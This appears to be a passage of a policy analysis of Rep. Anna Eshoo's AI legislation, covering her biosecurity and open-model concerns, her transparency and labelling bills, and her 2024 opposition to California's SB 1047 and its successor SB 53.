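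The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of online abuse in the United States, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, and several times more than that in 2025. These totals include closed models as well as open ones, and companies have become better at looking for such material, so the totals don't show how much of the harm would have happened without Stable Diffusion. Still, they make it hard to dismiss Eshoo's prediction as a moral panic, even though the remedy she suggested would have done little about the harm.

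### From images to biology

On October 18, 2022, less than four weeks after the first letter became public, Eshoo wrote to the same two White House offices about biosecurity. DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP* (2022) summarises her concern that people could use drug-discovery AI models to design lethal molecules. She cited Stable Diffusion as an example of what happens when developers release models without proper safeguards, and urged the government to be as vigilant about AI as about physical materials such as "molecules or biologics".

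Researchers had already shown the basic problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2023) describes an experiment in which they retrained a drug-development model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, the model produced 40,000 candidate molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

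That result is alarming, but it is a list of designs. Someone still has to make the molecule, and it may not work as predicted. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) makes the same point about DNA sequences: someone must physically produce and test a sequence to learn whether it does anything. An image generated by Stable Diffusion can do harm as soon as it exists, but a weapon requires materials and laboratory work, which give the government other places to intervene.

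Eshoo followed the second letter with a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (H.R. 4704; text in AGORA), which she and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 18, 2023. It would have required the federal official responsible for public health preparedness to assess whether advances in AI could help people develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons, intentionally or by accident. It named open-source models and large language models as examples. The bill set no deadline and gave no one power over AI developers.

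Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity* quotes Eshoo as saying that the bill "ensures that Congress understands the new threats". The bill's text was weaker than her description. It required the official to carry out the assessments, but said only that the work "may include", among other things, putting a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, the obvious way for Congress to see the results.

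The bill had three more co-sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, and a related bill in the Senate. LegiScan's tracking page for the bill (2023) lists its last action as referral to the House Subcommittee on Health on July 21, three days after its introduction. Eshoo was the senior Democrat on that subcommittee, but Republicans controlled its agenda. H.R. 4704 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

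The executive branch did some of the work anyway. The Department of Homeland Security reported in April 2024 on how AI affects chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited that report in the 2025 rule on model weights. Since then the government has focused more on laboratory work. A White House policy of November 5, 2026, requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on the suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

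Congress has not yet passed a law giving the government broad regulatory powers over AI in biology. In November 2026, the research service gave it the option, among others, of having the next biodefense threat assessment cover the risks of engineered organisms. This is similar to the study that Eshoo proposed in 2023.

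## Her regulatory bills and her opposition to California's SB 1047

Eshoo's biosecurity bill would only have required the government to study a risk. In 2023 and 2024 she also sponsored or cosponsored four broader AI bills, two of which would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforce new duties on AI companies. None of the four got out of committee. In August 2024 she urged California's leaders not to pass SB 1047, a state AI safety bill.

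### The commission bill

Ted Lieu led the *National AI Commission Act*, which he introduced with Eshoo and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, on June 20, 2023. Each party would have appointed half of the 20 commissioners, and no single background (computing, civil society, industry or government) could have supplied a majority. The commission would have given Congress a wider range of advice than it gets from company executives.

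The commission would have sent Congress any urgent proposals within six months of its appointment, and a plan for a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" six months later. Commissions often give Congress an excuse to wait. The sponsors evidently saw this, because they included a statement that the bill was not meant to hold up other AI legislation, but that statement binds nobody. AIP's *National AI Commission Act* (2023), a tracking page from a physics organisation, lists ten co-sponsors, five from each party, and no action after the bill's introduction.

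### The transparency bill

Beyer and Eshoo introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* on December 22, 2023. It would have given the FTC nine months to write rules on what providers of foundation models must disclose. Some of the information would have gone only to the FTC, and the rest would have appeared on the provider's website and a central FTC site. The FTC could have punished violations as unfair or deceptive business practices.

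The bill told the FTC to consider requiring information on:

- the sources, size and make-up of the training data, and how the company filtered and labelled it
- whether the company collects and keeps data from people who use the model
- the model's intended purposes, known limitations and past changes
- its results on standard tests, and its precautions for risky questions on subjects such as medicine, biological or chemical synthesis, and elections
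- the computing power needed to train and run it

Because the FTC only had to "consider" this list, it could have left out any item that companies fought hard enough.

The bill covered anyone whose model met two conditions. First, the model had to have more than 30,000 users or produce more than 100,000 outputs a month. These thresholds are low, since a start-up whose chatbot gave 3,400 answers a day would have passed the second. The model also had to be capable, perhaps after easy modification, of performing well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Each company would have had to judge its own model's capabilities before the FTC did, which would have given a company that wanted to avoid disclosure a reason to call its model harmless.

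Beyer introduced a new version on March 26, 2026, with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), from Jacobs's office. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* covers fewer small companies but is stricter with large ones.

| | December 2023 | March 2026 |
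|---|---|---|
| FTC's deadline for rules | Nine months | One year |
| Who is covered | Providers of potentially dangerous models with over 30,000 users or 100,000 outputs a month | Providers of models that are potentially dangerous, or have over 10 million users or downloads a month, or took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
| List of disclosures | FTC must consider it | FTC must require it |
| Information to help copyright owners | On the list | Not mentioned |
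| Open models | FTC must consider separate rules | Exempt if "fully open-source" |

The new version covers very popular models whether or not they are dangerous, which closes the loophole for companies that call their models harmless. The exemption for open models is harder to interpret because the bill does not define "fully open-source". The bill also counts downloads, which would be pointless if every downloadable model were exempt. The sponsors may have meant to exempt only developers who publish their data and code as well as their weights. That would make some sense, since those developers have less left to disclose, but people cannot learn from published code how a model responds to questions about making a weapon.

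Neither version would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but disclosure can help outsiders find problems. Researchers found the links to abuse images in LAION-5B because the dataset was public, but by then Stable Diffusion had been out for 16 months.

The 2023 bill lapsed with that Congress, and the 2026 bill will do the same in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Labels and environmental reporting

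Eshoo introduced the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* on March 21, 2024, with Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and two Democrats, Beyer and Valerie Foushee, as cosponsors. The bill would have required applications that generate images, video or audio to put a machine-readable label, which could be invisible to people, in each file. Providers would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent its removal. Large online platforms would have had to show users the information in the label and could not have removed it.

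The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have set up task forces to work out how to do all this. The FTC would then have had up to two years from the bill's passage to write regulations. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Eshoo introduced it, companies might not have had to label anything until mid-2026.

The labelling duty would have worked worst for open models, the kind that worried Eshoo in 2022. It applied to people who offer "a software application", which might not include a developer who only publishes weights. Someone running an open model at home can also delete the code that adds the label. The bill would have helped people recognise images from the big commercial services, but an unlabelled image could have been a photograph or a fake made on a home computer.

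BillTrack50 (2024) lists 19 sponsors, including two Republicans, and a last action of March 22, 2024, when the bill went to a subcommittee. Foushee took it up in April 2026, introducing a *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) with the same labelling duties as Eshoo's. Congress Docket (2026) shows that this bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In May she introduced a shorter *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8893, which keeps the NIST task forces but drops the duties on companies. That version went only to the Science Committee, which approved it 35 to 0 on June 25.

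Foushee probably cut the FTC provisions to help the bill advance, since without them it did not have to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee. As a result, the House Science Committee approved only the half of Eshoo's bill that places no requirements on companies. At the same session, Lofgren proposed a pilot programme to develop standards for telling users about AI content but withdrew the proposal, according to the committee.

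Eshoo's bill on AI's environmental effects would have imposed no requirements on companies. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024) lists her as lead sponsor, with three other Democrats. The Environmental Protection Agency would have studied the effects, and NIST would have brought experts together and created a voluntary reporting system. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts led the Senate version. The House bill went to a subcommittee in February 2024 and lapsed.

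In June 2026 the Science Committee also approved a narrower bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use, and another for voluntary templates for companies to document their models. Congress may therefore pass voluntary versions of much of what Eshoo proposed. That would suit companies that already keep good records, but it would do little to make other companies keep them.

### SB 1047 and the August 2024 letters

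Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to reduce that risk before release. They would also have had to publish their safety plans and be able to shut down models under their control. The state attorney general could have sued developers. In mid-August 2024 Wiener removed a planned AI agency and the threat of perjury charges from the bill, and limited lawsuits to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

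On August 15, eight House Democrats from California, led by Lofgren and including Eshoo, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that the bill posed "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, speaker of the State Assembly, welcoming the amendments but still opposing the bill.

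They argued first that nobody yet knew how to do what the bill required, because standards and tests for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped" and researchers disagreed even about definitions. Wiener (2024) had already answered this point in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, after Lofgren made it alone earlier that month. He noted that the largest developers had promised the White House that they would run such tests, and argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the eight members on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi added that the bill required only reasonable care.

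Wiener and Gandhi had the stronger argument, though by a smaller margin than they thought. A company's promise to run a test does not show that the test can detect danger. But what counts as "reasonable care" changes as knowledge improves, so a developer would not have broken the law by failing to use a test that did not exist.

Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal rules for the physical tools needed to make weapons. They pointed out that Californians could still download an open model released in another state. Wiener had answered a similar worry, that companies would leave California, by noting that the bill applied to any developer doing business there. That would have covered almost any large American company, but not an overseas developer with no business in California. Controlling physical tools is sensible for biological weapons, for the reasons given earlier, but it does nothing about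 cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered.

Lofgren and Eshoo also expected the bill to push developers towards closed models, which would hurt small companies and researchers and entrench the largest firms. Gandhi answered that the shutdown rule did not apply once a model had left its developer's control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model would become responsible for the result. But removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the cheap modifications most likely to cause trouble. Some developers might well have decided not to publish their weights.

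Lofgren and Eshoo also complained that the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of harms people were already suffering, such as scams and sexual images made without consent. Wiener answered that California passes separate bills for separate problems, and he listed nine others on subjects including deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse images. That is a good answer, since it would be strange to reject a bill for leaving out problems that other bills address. Newsom went on to sign 17 AI bills that year.

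Their last main argument was that states should leave this subject to Congress, because AI crosses borders and the federal government would have to negotiate international rules. Wiener and Gandhi both replied that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation for decades. Eshoo's own bills support their point, since those on the commission, transparency, labelling and environmental effects had all stalled by August 2024. Congress could also have overridden a California law later by passing a better one.

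Gandhi also accused the eight members of repeating industry talking points. Lofgren and Eshoo's letter did not include the most extreme of these, that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributes that claim to the start-up investor Y Combinator.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives reasons that only partly match those in the letters. He agreed that the science was still developing, but he also worried that the bill was too narrow, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He thought it should have considered whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The eight members may have made a veto easier for a Democratic governor, but large technology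 companies and investors were also lobbying for it, so it is hard to say how much the letters mattered.

Lofgren and Eshoo had supported three parts of the bill: whistleblower protections, the public computing cluster CalCompute, and the requirement that developers report publicly on safety. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members who had opposed SB 1047 to pass the whistleblower protections in Congress, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

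California did so first, with another Wiener bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (letter from Rep. Matsui's office, 2025), exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept all three parts in some form. It protects employees who report serious safety risks and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report on new models when they release them. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, but only once the legislature provides money, so Lofgren and Eshoo's doubts about funding were justified. It left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm and its shutdown requirement.

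SB 53 is therefore quite close to SB 1047 without the parts they disliked, but it is still a state law on a subject they thought California should leave to Congress.

### Open models in 2022 and 2024

In 2022 Eshoo held Stability AI responsible for what users did with Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 she and seven colleagues called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". The Foundation for American Innovation had made a similar argument against her in 2022. NetChoice made a related complaint in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

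The August 19 letter does not mention her 2022 request or explain the difference. It acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models but describes openness as critical to the safety of AI systems.

Part of the explanation may be that Eshoo sent the 2022 letters alone, while Lofgren led the letter of August 15, 2024. The letter of August 19 lists one of Lofgren's committee aides as its contact, and many of its arguments and some of its wording come from the letter Lofgren sent Wiener on August 7, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. The 2022 letters are probably the better guide to Eshoo's own views on open models, although she chose to sign the letters of August 15 and 19.

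She may have changed her mind. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended monitoring open models without restricting them for the time being, and Lofgren cited its report. In December 2024 the House AI Task Force similarly found that open models encourage innovation and competition and that there was little evidence for restricting them. It recommended that the government keep monitoring their risks and concentrate on demonstrable harms and physical threats. Eshoo was only one of the task force's 24 members, so its report is weak evidence of her own opinion. If she changed her mind, it was probably after 2023, because her July 2023 biosecurity bill named open-source models as a possible danger and the December 2023 transparency bill did not exempt them.

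A more charitable explanation, that she always cared most about harms that had already happened, fits only part of her record. It fits her labelling bill and the Stable Diffusion letter, which described images people had made, but not her second letter of 2022, on AI and biology, or the bill that followed it. That letter and bill dealt with weapons that nobody was known to have made with AI, the sort of danger she and Lofgren called speculative in 2024.

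Her preference for federal action explains more of her record. She asked the White House for controls in 2022, all her regulatory bills were federal, and in 2024 she told California to defer to Congress. Privacy is the obvious counterexample, since she had fought to keep California's stronger rules. The August 19 letter addresses this by arguing that the federal interest is greater in AI safety. That is reasonable for export controls and weapons, but less so for a duty to test products before selling them.

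Eshoo's preference for federal rules can account for her opposition to SB 1047, but it does not explain the defence of open models, because a federal version of the bill would have discouraged developers from publishing weights just as much. That defence looks like a change from 2022, either in her own view or in what she was willing to sign with Lofgren.
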